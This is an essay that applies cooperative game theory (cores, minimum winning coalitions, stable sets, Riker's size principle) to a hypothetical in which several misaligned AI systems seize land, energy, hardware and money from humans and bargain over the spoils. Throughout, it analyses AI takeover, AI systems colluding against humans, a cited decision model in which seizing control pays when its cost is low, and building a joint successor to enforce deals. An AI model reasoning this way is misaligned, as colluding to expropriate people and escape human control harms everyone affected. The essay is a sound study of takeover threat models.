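# Empty cores and minimum winning coalitions: would AI systems agree on how to divide resources taken from humans?

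## The scenario and the language of coalition games

Cooperative game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies what parties can obtain by acting together and how they might divide it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in 1944, and the political scientist William Riker applied it to politics in a 1962 book on how coalitions form. The theory can also help us ask whether several advanced AI systems with different goals could agree on how to divide resources they had taken, or were in a position to take, from humans.

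The question arises only if more than one AI system is powerful enough to matter. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in every area of ability), describes two ways this could happen. No laboratory might gain a significant lead, so that many systems of similar ability exist at once, or a leading laboratory might deliberately run several systems, hoping to play them off against each other. In both cases, the systems share no goals with humans or with one another. Humans hold land, energy, computing hardware and money that all of the systems could use, and no system is strong enough to overpower all the others and keep everything.

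A lone AI system would face a simpler choice. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models one that earns a reward r at every step, values each future step at 99% of the one before, and runs a 1% risk per step that humans shut it down for good. Staying under human control is then worth about 50r. Seizing control is worth 99r minus a one-off cost, so it is the better choice whenever that cost is below about 49r. Saklakov assumes that the attempt succeeds and that the system receives all the reward afterwards, and leaves the case of several AI systems to future work. With several systems, each one's gain from a takeover would depend on its share, so none could count on the full 99r.

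### Taking the resources and dividing them

The systems that must take part for the capture of the resources to succeed can be quite different from those that must agree before a division can be imposed on everyone else. Suppose only one AI system has access to the payment network through which the money has to move. The others need it during the capture, but they may well be able to outvote or overpower it the next day. Another system might contribute nothing to the capture and still be too strong afterwards for the others to ignore.

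The gap is easy to see in models of division by force. In the economist James Jordan's pillage game, any coalition can take the wealth of any less powerful one, at no cost and with certainty (*Pillage and property*, Jordan 2006, calls it a model of Hobbesian anarchy). Under that rule, an AI system stronger than the humans who own a mine could take the mine by itself if the other systems did not intervene, but it could not hold the mine against a stronger system that wanted it. In a later variant, from *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia 2015), a coalition's size counts before its wealth. Even there, the pillagers need only a majority of the players directly affected by the pillage, which can be fewer than half of all players.

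The two questions are connected because a system that expects to do badly in the division has less reason to join the capture. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, relies on this link when it argues that an AI system that helps expropriate humans must then wonder whether it is the next target. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* relies on it in the opposite direction, since its AI systems join forces against humans partly because they foresee a fair way to share the gains. We can't rely on either inference until we know how the systems would divide the gains, and the language of coalition games gives us a way to work that out.

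### Divide the dollar, by unanimity and by majority

The standard model of pure division is divide the dollar. In Narahari's lecture notes *Coalitional Games* (2012), three players have 300 units to divide, and each proposes a split. Under the unanimity rule, they all get nothing unless all three proposals match. Under the majority rule, two matching proposals are enough, and their split takes effect for all three players.

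A *coalition* is any group of players, such as players 1 and 2. Single players and the full set usually count as coalitions too. The *characteristic function*, written v, gives the amount each coalition can secure for itself whatever the others do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern computed it pessimistically, by assuming that everyone outside the coalition does their best to hurt it. Under unanimity, v is 300 for all three players together and 0 for every smaller coalition. Under majority rule, v is 300 for any two or three players and 0 for a single player.

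A single number can describe what a coalition can win only if there is *transferable utility*, meaning that the players can split the prize in any proportion and pass it between them without loss. If player 1 hands 10 units to player 2, player 1 loses exactly 10 and player 2 gains exactly 10. Political scientists call such transfers side payments. The economist Martin Shubik pointed out that they need not involve money in his 1961 referee report on Riker's manuscript. In *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, Damiani (2026) recovered the report from Shubik's papers.

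In a *fixed-sum game*, what a coalition can secure and what everyone outside it can secure always add up to the same total. Dividing 300 by majority rule is a fixed-sum game, because any pair can secure 300 and the third player 0. Results about zero-sum games carry over to it, since subtracting 100 from each player's share makes the shares sum to zero. Dividing the same 300 by unanimity is not a fixed-sum game, because neither a pair nor the third player can secure anything without the other, and the whole prize is lost if they fail to agree.

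A *winning coalition* is one that can impose its division on everyone else, as any two of the three players can under majority rule. It is a *minimum winning coalition* if it stops winning when any member leaves. A pair meets this definition, but all three players together do not, since any one of them could leave and the other two would still win. Many authors call this a "minimal" winning coalition, as *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) does, and Riker sometimes used "minimum" more strictly, for the winning coalition with the least total weight.

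A coalition *blocks* a division when it can secure more for every member. With transferable utility, a coalition can block a division exactly when its members' shares add up to less than the coalition's value under v (Manea 2017, *Cooperative Games*). Under majority rule, for example, players 2 and 3 block the split (150, 150, 0) because they hold 150 between them and could secure 300, which they could divide as (0, 225, 75).

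The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. Under unanimity it contains every way of sharing out the full 300, even (300, 0, 0), because players 2 and 3 can secure nothing without player 1. Narahari (2012) observes in *The Core* that a core with very many divisions gives little reason to expect any particular one. Under majority rule the core is empty, for reasons given in the next section.

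A game with a *veto player*, a party without which no coalition wins, lies between the two rules. Suppose a split needs the agreement of player 1 and either player 2 or player 3. The core then contains only (300, 0, 0). If player 2 gets anything, players 1 and 3 hold less than the 300 they could secure together, so they can block the split. Players 1 and 2 can likewise block any split that gives something to player 3. The core therefore excludes (200, 50, 50), the kind of split many people would guess and one that Narahari lists among the plausible outcomes.

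A *null player*, at the other extreme, is a party that never turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, give an example in which three members hold 4, 2 and 1 votes and 4 votes are enough to win. The member with 4 votes decides every outcome, so the other two are null players even though they hold 3 of the 7 votes. To see who has influence, we therefore need to know which coalitions win, not only how many votes each member holds.

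### Five parties and 100 units

One example illustrates all the theories. Four AI systems, A, B, C and D, have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The fifth party, H, is a human faction, meaning a part of humanity that bargains as one, such as a state or an alliance of firms. H has power 1 in the weak case and 2.5 in the strong case. The resources to be divided, called the *spoils*, total 100 units. Humans who belong to no faction have no power in the game, though the resources at stake are theirs.

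A coalition wins if it holds more than half of the total power. That means more than 11.5 in the weak case, where the total is 23, and more than 12.25 in the strong case, where the total is 24.5. Requiring more than half is the usual way to prevent two rival coalitions from both winning, as *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) explains for parliaments. No coalition in either case holds exactly half the power, so whenever a coalition loses, the parties outside it win. The game is therefore fixed-sum, because one side can secure 100 and the other 0.

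| Coalition | Weak case (H has 1, more than 11.5 wins) | Strong case (H has 2.5, more than 12.25 wins) |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 13, minimum winning | 13, minimum winning |
| B and D | 14, minimum winning | 14, minimum winning |
| C and D | 15, minimum winning | 15, minimum winning |
| D and H | 11, loses | 12.5, minimum winning |
| A, B and C | 12, minimum winning | 12, loses |
| A, B, C and H | 13, wins, but does not need H | 14.5, minimum winning |

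In the weak case, the minimum winning coalitions are D with any one of A, B and C, or A, B and C together. In the strong case, they are D with any one other party, or all four others together. D is not a veto player in either case, since the others can win together without it. H is a null player in the weak case because adding its 1 unit of power never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the strong case, H can replace A, B or C in any coalition without changing whether that coalition wins, although C has twice H's power.

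Both structures appear in textbooks. The weak case matches a parliament in Narahari's *Coalitional Games*, where four parties hold 45, 25, 15 and 12 seats and a bill needs 51 votes. The largest party, like D, can win with any one partner, and the three smaller parties, like D's rivals, can win together with 52 votes. The strong case matches an exercise in *The Core* about one big player and four small ones. The theory depends only on which coalitions win, so any result about those games also holds for the matching case here.

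### What the example leaves out

The prize is fixed at 100, so fighting over it destroys nothing and whoever holds it produces nothing new. Riker's theory rests on a similar assumption. Shubik thought Riker relied on it too heavily, but that much of the analysis would survive without it. The assumption is quite strong for resources seized by force. *The case for AI property rights* argues that economic activity collapses when owners fear expropriation, and cites the Bolsheviks' nationalisations between 1918 and 1921. If that is right, the size of the prize depends on how the parties obtain it.

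In the example, everyone knows each party's power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. Parties with powers of 3 and 4 have a combined power of 7, regardless of how well they work together or how much they trust each other. Power also stays the same when the spoils change hands. This is doubtful for AI systems, because computing hardware is both worth seizing and a source of strength. If D received 50 units and turned them into hardware, its power would probably no longer be 10 in the next round. Jordan lets power depend on what each party holds, so a pillage game has no characteristic function.

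The example also assumes that transfers are free, so a system that wants only computing time can accept land or money instead and exchange it at no loss. It assumes too that any coalition can negotiate, and that its members will change their plan once they see that the change benefits all of them. The game theorist Roger Myerson calls this effective negotiation. For H, this may be the least plausible assumption, because two AI systems could perhaps agree on terms long before any human had read the first draft. Later sections relax these assumptions one at a time.

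### Four expectations

Writers who have considered such situations expect four different outcomes. One is that no division would last, because a rival majority could always form by offering some members of the winning majority more. Riker held instead that winners keep their coalition as small as they can, which would shut out any party whose help they do not need. Models of rule by force, such as Jordan's, bear on both views because they concern whether a ruling group would ever stop robbing or expelling its own members. A third expectation is that AI systems would settle on a division that leaves humans out. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* suggests that they could build a joint successor with a weighted mixture of their goals and hand it everything. The fourth is that some or all humans would keep a share, either because AI systems would want secure property rights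 for their own benefit or because a human faction would be worth having as an ally.

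## The view that no division of the spoils can hold

On this view, AI systems would re-divide the spoils endlessly because the parties that lose out under the current deal have a reason to look for a rival majority. Since they hold little or nothing, they can make generous offers to potential partners and still gain. The argument depends only on which coalitions win, so it applies even if the systems are neither hostile nor irrational. For three equal parties, the proof takes a few lines.

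### Three equal parties

Let X, Y and Z be AI systems of equal power that divide 100 units by majority. In any division, at least one system gets something, and the other two can form a majority, take that system's share and split it. This is true of every division, so the core is empty.

A slightly longer proof shows how far the spoils fall short of what stability would require. Write x, y and z for the three shares. A division is in the core only if no pair holds less than it could secure, which gives three conditions:

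x + y ≥ 100

y + z ≥ 100

x + z ≥ 100

Each share appears twice on the left, so adding the conditions gives 2(x + y + z) ≥ 300. The shares would have to add up to at least 150, but there are only 100 units. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, gives a general condition. If each pair can secure a and all three together can secure b, the core is empty unless b is at least 3a/2. When the parties are only dividing loot, the third member adds nothing to the total, so b equals a and the core is empty.

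For example, X and Y might first agree on (50, 50, 0). Z has nothing, so it offers Y 60 and keeps 40, and (0, 60, 40) replaces the original deal. Now X has nothing and offers Z an even split. Z prefers 50 to 40, so they move to (50, 0, 50). Y then offers X 55, which gives (55, 45, 0). Y and Z can now go back to (0, 60, 40), since Y gains 15 and Z gains 40, and the same three deals can repeat forever.

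Two parties gain at every step, but the parties gain very little from a full round. Over the three repeating deals, X and Y average 35 units each and Z averages 30. If every party lost just 2 units with each change of deal, all three would on average do worse than under a permanent equal split. Even so, any two of them could gain immediately by abandoning the equal split and taking 50 units each, leaving the third with nothing.

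### Veto players and the five-party example

With more parties, it becomes harder to find the right conditions to add up. A theorem that Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved separately in the 1960s gives a general test. Assign every coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, so that for each party the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to exactly 1. The core is non-empty if and only if every such assignment satisfies

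Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N),

where v is the characteristic function and N is the set of all the parties. Manea suggests thinking of the weights as time. Each party has one unit of time to spread over its coalitions, and a coalition that is active for half the time produces half its value. The core is empty exactly when some timetable would produce more than everyone could by working together full time.

For X, Y and Z, each pair gets a weight of one half and every other coalition gets zero. Each party belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to 1. The sum on the left is 3 × ½ × 100 = 150, which exceeds 100, so the core is empty.

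The same test works for the five-party example, in which A, B, C and D have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, and the human faction H has 1 in the weak case and 2.5 in the strong case. In the weak case, the weights are one third on each of the pairs AD, BD and CD, two thirds on the coalition ABC, and 1 on H alone, which can secure nothing. The weighted sum is 166⅔. In the strong case, the weights are one quarter on each of D's four pairs and three quarters on the coalition of everyone except D, and the sum is 175. The core is empty in both cases, and the shortfall is greater when the humans have enough power to affect which coalitions win.

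When every coalition either wins everything or gets nothing, a quicker test is to look for a veto player, because the core is empty without one. The proof is an exercise in TU Graz's *Game Theory WS 2013/2014, 13. Exercise Sheet*. Suppose there is no veto player. Then each party is left out of some winning coalition. In a core division, that coalition must already hold all 100 units, because otherwise it could secure more for each of its members. So the party left out gets nothing. The same is true of every party, so nobody gets anything. That is impossible when they are dividing 100 units, so no core division exists.

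If there are veto players, any division of the 100 units among them alone is in the core. Every winning coalition includes all of them, so it already holds all 100 units, the most it could secure. No other division is in the core because, by the argument above, a party without a veto must get nothing.

Nobody has a veto in the five-party example, since the others can win without D, and D can win with any one of A, B and C. One side always wins in the example, so if the others needed D to win, D could win alone. D would therefore need more than half of all the power before any division was safe, and the only safe division would give D everything.

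The table shows a cycle of deals for each case, with the shares in the order A, B, C, D, H. After the last deal, C and D can return to the first.

| Weak case | Coalition that agrees | Strong case | Coalition that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 40, 60, 0) | C and D | (0, 0, 40, 60, 0) | C and D |
| (35, 0, 0, 65, 0) | A and D | (0, 0, 0, 70, 30) | D and H |
| (40, 30, 30, 0, 0) | A, B and C | (20, 20, 20, 0, 40) | A, B, C and H |

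In the weak case, H never gets anything, because a winning coalition has no reason to give a null player a share. In the strong case, H gets 0, 30 and 40 in turn. Endless re-dividing could therefore sometimes give a human faction a share, but only if the faction could turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Humans outside the faction would get nothing in either case.

The veto-player result also explains why AI systems might agree easily before the capture and not at all afterwards. Suppose the capture succeeds only if A, B, C and D all take part. Each is then a veto player, and every division of the 100 units among them is in the core, whether 25 each or 70 for D and 10 for each of the others. Once they have the resources, a majority of the power is enough to change the division. If they divided the resources equally, A and D, who have 13 of the 23 units of power in the weak case, can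 take the 50 units that B and C hold. If the division favoured D, A, B and C can together take D's 70.

A system that foresaw this would have little trust in a share promised in advance. It might demand its share during the capture, while it still had its veto, or try to keep control of something the others would keep needing. It might also decline to take part.

### From Edgeworth to McKelvey

The idea of recontracting is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Francis Edgeworth (1881) described people who drop a contract for a better one without the other side's consent, as an auctioneer does when a higher bid comes in. Edgeworth called a contract a final settlement if nobody could vary it by recontracting within the field of competition, which is close to the modern idea of a division in the core. He meant some of this reasoning to apply to political struggles for power as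 well as commercial struggles for wealth.

Edgeworth looked to competition to narrow down the indefinite number of final settlements open to two isolated traders. Dividing spoils poses the reverse difficulty, because when any majority can take everything, competition for partners leaves no final settlement.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised in 1944 that division P can beat Q, Q can beat R, and R can beat P, because a different coalition backs each change. They regarded such circles as typical of social organisation, and built their theory around sets of divisions rather than a single best one. Donald Gillies developed the core as a separate concept in the 1950s. Chander dates the core to almost a decade after stable sets, which it has since overshadowed.

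The best-known results of this kind in political science are Richard McKelvey's. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey 1976) considers voters who choose among policies that differ in several respects, such as spending on schools and on defence. It shows that if every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, the voting cycles run through the entire space of policies. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) shows under more general conditions that a path of majority votes leads from almost any policy to almost any other, so whoever controls the order of votes could steer the group almost anywhere.

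Something similar can happen with spoils. Starting from (50, 50, 0), Y and Z can move to (0, 60, 40), then X and Z to (50, 0, 50), then X and Y to (98, 2, 0), and finally Y and Z to (1, 3, 96). Two of the three parties gain at each step. Yet by the end Z has gone from nothing to 96 units, while X and Y have fallen from 50 each to 1 and 3. X and Y would have to be remarkably short-sighted to go along with this.

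Feld, Grofman and Miller replied to McKelvey that there are significant limits on what an agenda setter can achieve. In the policy spaces he studied, it is much easier to move a group towards the centre than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end somewhere central. This is less reassuring when the parties are dividing spoils, because the obvious central outcome is an equal split, and a majority always prefers (50, 50, 0) to that.

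### What follows from an empty core

These results show only that, for any division, some winning coalition could secure more for all its members. They do not show that AI systems would keep re-dividing what they had taken. If a division does last, something other than the balance of power must be sustaining it. As Ray observes, an empty core yields no prediction, yet something still has to happen. We cannot infer from an empty core which coalition will form, how long its deal will last, or whether the parties will take turns at being left out.

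Predicting endless re-dividing also requires assuming that breaking a deal destroys nothing, that no deal is binding, that the parties look only one step ahead, and that any coalition can make an offer at any time. Each of the most important replies to this view rejects one of these assumptions.

### When breaking away is costly

Suppose a coalition that breaks away destroys a fraction c of the spoils, so a pair can secure only 100(1 − c) units. Under an equal three-way split, each pair holds 66⅔ units, so it gains nothing by breaking away if 100(1 − c) ≤ 66⅔, that is, if c is at least one third. If c is smaller, no division is stable, because when all parties are alike, the core is either empty or contains the equal split, as Ray proves.

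When c is above one third, other divisions become stable too. The pair that leaves out X holds 100 − x and could secure 100 − 100c, so it gains nothing by breaking away as long as x is no greater than 100c. A division is therefore in the core if and only if nobody's share exceeds 100c. If breaking away destroys 40 units, (40, 40, 20) is stable but (50, 50, 0) is not. If it destroys 50, both are stable. With a moderate loss, then, only fairly even divisions are stable, while with a large one, a deal that leaves somebody with nothing can be stable too.

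With n equal parties, where n is odd, the smallest majority has (n + 1)/2 members. An equal split gives them 100(n + 1)/2n units in total, and by breaking away they could secure 100(1 − c). The split therefore holds if

c ≥ 1 − (n + 1)/2n = (n − 1)/2n.

Larger majorities would have to share the same amount among more members, so they are less of a threat. The threshold is one third for three parties, two fifths for five and three sevenths for seven, and it approaches one half as the number of parties grows. Adding AI systems of equal power would therefore make an equal division harder to protect, at least when the number of systems stays odd.

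By the Bondareva–Shapley test, the core of the five-party example is non-empty in the weak case when 166⅔ × (1 − c) is no more than 100, which requires a loss c of at least 40%. At exactly 40%, the only stable division gives D 40 units, A, B and C 20 each, and H nothing. In the strong case, the threshold is three sevenths, or about 43%, at which D gets about 43 units and each of the others, including H, gets about 14. These figures assume that every coalition short of all five parties loses the same share by breaking away. If the four AI systems could drop H without any loss, no stable division would give H anything, even in the strong case.

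Losses of a third or more are plausible for some resources but not for others, since land survives a conflict far better than data centres do. A party that fears exclusion may also be able to cause such losses itself. If each of three equal parties holds a third of the spoils and can credibly threaten to destroy it, these threats are just enough to protect the equal split.

### When the first agreement binds

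Recontracting can continue only while contracts are provisional. Edgeworth's perfect field of competition therefore excludes any "precontract" by which two or more people agree not to recontract without the consent of all. If X and Y could sign such an agreement at (50, 50, 0), neither could accept Z's later offer of 60 without the other's consent. The three might compete to form a majority before anyone signed, but the competition would end once two of them had bound themselves.

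Ray's notes contain a model of bargaining over irreversible agreements. A party picked at random proposes a coalition and a division. If everyone in that coalition accepts, its members leave with their shares. Otherwise, the party that refused makes the next proposal. Everyone values a payoff one round later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

With three equal parties, the proposer does best by offering one partner the least it will accept. If a proposer can expect to keep p, its partner will accept δp, so p = 100 − δp and p = 100/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps about 52.6 units, the partner gets about 47.4, and the third party gets nothing. They reach this agreement in the first round, although the core is empty. In David Baron and John Ferejohn's better-known model of bargaining in legislatures, the proposer also secures only the support it needs.

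But this result depends on the details of the bargaining. Manea presents a model by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which any party can interrupt with a new proposal before everyone has accepted the current one. The parties lose nothing by waiting, and they can replace even an accepted proposal with one that includes all the members of the earlier coalition. Perry and Reny consider equilibria in which each party reacts only to the current proposals and to who is still present. Every such equilibrium leads to a core division, so no such equilibrium exists when the core is empty. Whether binding contracts stop the cycle therefore depends partly on whether Z can make Y a better offer before Y signs.

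The contracts also need an enforcer. Firms can take each other to court, but AI systems that had overpowered humans would have no court above them. They would need some way to bind themselves, such as the joint successor that *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* proposes. Even if binding contracts were possible, they wouldn't help the party left out, because they would make its exclusion permanent.

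### Stable sets and fixed allotments

Even without contracts, parties that look further ahead have reason to refuse some attractive offers. When Z offers Y 60 units to abandon (50, 50, 0), Y might realize that X, left with nothing, will offer Z an even split. Z would accept, and Y would get nothing. If Y expects this, it does better to keep its 50.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *stable set* describes conventions that could work this way. Here, one division blocks another if every member of some winning coalition gets more under it. A set of divisions is stable if no division in the set blocks another in the set, and every division outside it is blocked by at least one inside.

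For X, Y and Z, the divisions (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50) form a stable set. Moving from one of these to another makes one party better off and one worse off, and leaves the third unchanged. No majority gains, so no division in the set blocks another. In any division outside the set, at least two parties have less than 50, because if two had 50 or more, they would have exactly 50 each and the division would be in the set. Those two parties would both gain from the division in the set that gives them 50 each.

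None of the three divisions is in the core. For example, (0, 60, 40) still blocks (50, 50, 0). But (50, 0, 50) blocks (0, 60, 40), which returns the parties to an even split between two allies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as an accepted standard of behaviour, which here would be that allies share equally. This standard doesn't determine which two parties become allies, and it works only if all three expect the others to follow it.

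Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, give another reason to take the even splits seriously. They require a breakaway group to divide its gains by the same bargaining rule that everyone else uses. Many threats are then no longer credible, and a solution that wastes nothing can exist even when the core is empty. If the rule treats all parties alike, Z cannot credibly promise Y 60 of 100 units, because the two would split them equally once they were on their own. A pair can then object to a division only if both members have less than 50, so the three even splits are again the only divisions to which no pair can object.

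The number of systems could also matter. Jordan and Obadia find that for any odd number of players, ordinary majority rule has exactly one stable set that treats all players alike, and that their majority version of the pillage game has the same one. With an even number of players, four or more, the pillage version has no such set. Four AI systems of equal power might therefore lack an even-handed convention that three or five could adopt.

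Other stable sets treat the parties very differently. A *discriminatory* set fixes Z's share at some amount k below 50 and contains every way of splitting the remaining 100 − k between X and Y. Within the set, X can gain only if Y loses, and Z's share never changes, so no majority prefers one division to another. Any division outside the set gives Z either more or less than k. If Z has more, X and Y can both gain by cutting its share back to k. If Z has less, it can join whichever of X and Y has the smaller share. That party has at most 50, and the set contains divisions that would give it more than 50, so it and Z can both gain.

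A conquered group could be in Z's position, with a fixed allotment and no part in bargaining over the rest. *Von Neumann-Morgernstern Modified Generalized Raiffa Solution* points out that the excluded player's payoff could be negative under some interpretations, which would fit a group that had to keep paying tribute. Owen (1970), in *The Four-Person Constant-Sum Games; Discriminatory Solutions on the Main Diagonal*, reports that every fixed-sum game with four players has discriminatory solutions, so they are not limited to three-player games.

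A weak group keeps its allotment because it can help either powerful group gain at the other's expense, not because the powerful simply leave it alone. Suppose k is 10 and X, Y and Z currently hold (45, 45, 10). X and Y could take Z's 10 units and move to (50, 50, 0). They might be deterred because Z could then agree with Y on (30, 60, 10), at X's expense, or make a similar deal with X at Y's expense.

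H has no such ability in the weak case, and no stable set gives it anything. Suppose a stable set contained a division P in which H had a positive share. The four AI systems could all do better by dividing that share among themselves, which gives a new division Q. Q blocks P, so Q must lie outside the set, and some division R inside the set must block Q. The winning coalition that prefers R would still win without H, because H is a null player. Its other members get more under R than under Q, and more under Q than under P. R therefore blocks P, which is impossible if both belong to the same stable set.

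In the strong case H is not a null player, so this proof no longer applies. But Owen (1966), in *Discriminatory solutions of n-person games*, gives a further reason for doubt. He studied stable sets in which two players bargain and all the others have fixed shares, and found that at most one of those shares can be more than zero. In the five-party example, even that one must be zero. The two that bargain have to be able to win together, so one of them is D. If D then took all 100 units, only the other parties acting together could take them back, and most of them would gain nothing by restoring the old arrangement. Owen's result does not cover sets in which three or more parties bargain.

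The three-player majority pillage game also has no discriminatory stable sets. Jordan and Obadia show that it has only one stable set, which must therefore be the set of three even splits.

### Why legislatures look stable

The economist Gordon Tullock observed that acts of legislation "remain unchanged for very long periods of time", although one would expect parliaments to keep repealing their own laws if majority rule were as unstable as theory implies. He said that theory and reality therefore seem to be in sharp conflict. LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011), which quotes him, gives the example of candidates for the US Congress, who promise to repeal the previous majority's laws but rarely manage to do so.

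The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered that procedure prevents most possible cycles. A majority might prefer another policy to the current one, but a committee may never send it to the floor, or the other chamber may reject it. Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability?*, distinguish preference cycles from voting cycles, because members' preferences can form a cycle even if their votes never do. An outcome that is stable only because of procedural rules is a structure-induced equilibrium.

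Riker objected that people choose the rules too. Members who dislike the outcome that a rule produces have a reason to change the rule, so the cycling could move from policies to procedures. Shepsle and Weingast replied that changing the rules often takes more than a simple majority, that those in control may punish a failed attempt, and that the existing arrangement stays in force until something defeats it. The US Senate illustrates both sides. An amendment to its rules needs only a majority to pass but two thirds to close debate (Shepsle 2016), yet the Senate writes its own rules, including the rules for revising them.

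The objection seems stronger for AI systems that divide spoils by force. Suppose they adopted a rule that only X could make proposals. X could offer Z a single unit to move from (50, 50, 0) to (99, 0, 1), and would then have almost nothing to gain from another change. This would end the cycle, but Y and Z would hold 1 unit between them and could still take everything together. In a legislature, Y and Z would have to follow a procedure to amend the rules, but a winning coalition of AI systems can by definition impose its division on everyone else, so it could ignore the rule.

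The risk of a failed challenge could still deter them. Suppose that X, Y and Z have an equal split, and that a pair trying to overturn it has a probability q of failing and losing everything. The attempt is worth 100(1 − q) units to the pair on average, compared with the 66⅔ it already holds. If the systems care only about their average number of units, a one-in-three chance of failure protects the equal split just as well as the destruction of a third of the spoils would. Deterrence of this kind would require real uncertainty about who would win, which the five-party example rules out.

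## The view that winners keep their coalition as small as possible

Even if rival majorities kept replacing one another, we might be able to predict how large each majority would be. In both cycles of deals in the five-party example, every coalition that reached an agreement was a minimum winning coalition. Riker argued that we should expect this whenever rational players divide a fixed prize, because a member the winners do not need would take a share that the others could keep. His claim, known as the *size principle*, is only about the size of the winning coalition, so it is compatible with endless changes in who belongs to it.

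### From a fixed prize to a small coalition

Riker started from zero-sum games, where winners gain exactly what losers lose. Suppose five equally strong parties hold 20 units each, and any majority can take everything the others hold. Three winners take 40 units from the other two, a gain of 13⅓ each. If a fourth party joins them, they take only 20 units from the one remaining loser, a gain of 5 each. If all five join, nobody gains because there is no one left to take from. Each extra member reduces each winner's gain, because there is less to take and more parties share it.

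For this reason Riker regarded a coalition of everyone as worthless, but its members can still gain when the spoils come from people outside the game. If five AI systems take 100 units from humans and share them equally, each gets 20. Subtracting 20 from every share turns this into the zero-sum game above, where the coalition of everyone gains nothing. "Worthless" here therefore only means no better than an equal split. Any three of the systems could do better by splitting the 100 units among themselves, which would give them 33⅓ each.

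The winners then expel members they don't need. If four equal parties have won and hold 25 units each, any three of them can expel the fourth and share its 25 units. They can't then expel another member, because the remaining two would lose to the other three parties. The coalition therefore stops shrinking once it needs every remaining member.

*Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"* reproduces two versions of Riker's principle. The first is that in a zero-sum game with side payments, rational players and perfect information, "only minimum winning coalitions occur". The second is that in social situations similar to such a game, people form "coalitions just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". The second version is weaker because people can be wrong or unsure about how much support they need.

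### Who is in the smallest coalition?

In the five-party example, A, B, C and D have power 3, 4, 5 and 10, and H has 1 in the weak case or 2.5 in the strong case. The weak case has four minimum winning coalitions and the strong case has five. Only one in each case meets Riker's stricter definition, which requires the least total weight.

In the weak case, the lightest winning coalition is A, B and C, with 12 units of power. The next lightest, A and D, has 13. The coalition of A, B and C leaves out both the humans (H), who are the weakest party, and D, the strongest. In the strong case, A, B and C can no longer win, and the lightest winning coalition is D and H, with 12.5. A, B and C then get nothing, although each is stronger than H. The size principle therefore works against weak parties only when they are not in the lightest winning coalition.

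Being slightly stronger would not always help H. D and H form the lightest winning coalition when H's power is between 2 and 3. If H's power were 3.5, D and H together would have 13.5, while A and D would have 13 and could still win. A would then replace H as the lighter partner.

One reason to care about a coalition's total weight, beyond whether it passes the threshold, is that partners may share in proportion to the power they bring. Lenine's *Explaining coalitions* describes a well-known regularity called Gamson's law, under which parties in a coalition government receive ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute. Under this rule, every party does best in the lightest winning coalition it can join. In the weak case, A, B and C would get 25, 33 and 42 units by joining together, but only 23, 29 and 33 by each pairing with D instead. In the strong case, D would get 80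 units with H and 77 with A.

If the parties bargain freely instead, there is little reason to expect the lightest coalition. In the strong case, D can win with any one of A, B, C and H, so all four are equally useful to D, and each can compete by accepting a smaller share than the others. H would have to accept a low enough share for D to choose it. We would need a reason to expect AI systems to share proportionally before relying on the stricter version.

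Riker's example of a lightest coalition has the same structure as the weak case without H. In 1825 the US House of Representatives had to choose a president, with one vote for each of the 24 states. By Riker's count, John Quincy Adams had the support of 9 states, Andrew Jackson 7, and William Crawford and Henry Clay 4 each. Adams could win with any one of the others, and the other three could win together. Clay, who was no longer a candidate, joined Adams, giving them exactly the 13 states they needed. Clay became Secretary of State. Adams could also have won with Jackson, but their coalition would have had 16 states, and Jackson would have had a claim to a much larger share.

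### How uncertainty enlarges coalitions

Riker thought that people who do not know how much support they have will look for more than they need. He imagined 101 players, of whom 51 make a majority. Two loyal blocs have 48 members each, and the other five players are uncommitted. Each bloc needs three of the five, and would make exactly three offers if it were certain they would be accepted.

Suppose instead that each uncommitted player has an 80% chance of accepting an offer, independently of the others, and ignore the rival bloc for simplicity. Three offers then bring a majority only 51% of the time, because all three players have to accept. Four offers succeed 82% of the time and five 94%. A bloc that makes five offers also ends up with more members than it needs about 74% of the time.

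Riker's version has no such numbers. *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"* points out that his version does not explain why a bloc would approach a fourth player rather than make better offers to three. The choice presumably depends on why players refuse. A higher offer helps if they are holding out for more, but not if they have already promised to join the other side or never receive the offer.

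Uncertainty about power could matter a great deal to H in the weak case, where A, B and C win by only half a unit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that C's power is 4 and not 5. The total would then be 22, and A, B and C would have 11, which is exactly half and not enough to win. With H they would have 12 and would win. If they must choose a coalition before learning C's true power, they can expect an average of 80 units without H and 100 with it. They would gain by offering H anything up to 20 units, even though H is a null player if C's power is 5.

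Riker concluded that coalitions come closer to the minimum size as information improves. If AI systems could measure one another's power much more accurately than states can, a weak human faction would lose most of its value as insurance.

Allowing for beliefs makes the principle hard to test, because anyone can explain an oversized coalition by saying that its members were unsure of winning. Riker therefore looked at coalitions that plainly had more members than they needed and asked whether their leaders tried to shrink them.

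### Butterworth's bribe

Not all game theorists were impressed by Riker's derivation. Oskar Morgenstern advised Princeton University Press against publishing the book, complaining that its account of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps". The most productive criticism came from the political scientist Robert Butterworth in 1971, in an exchange that Damiani reconstructs in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*.

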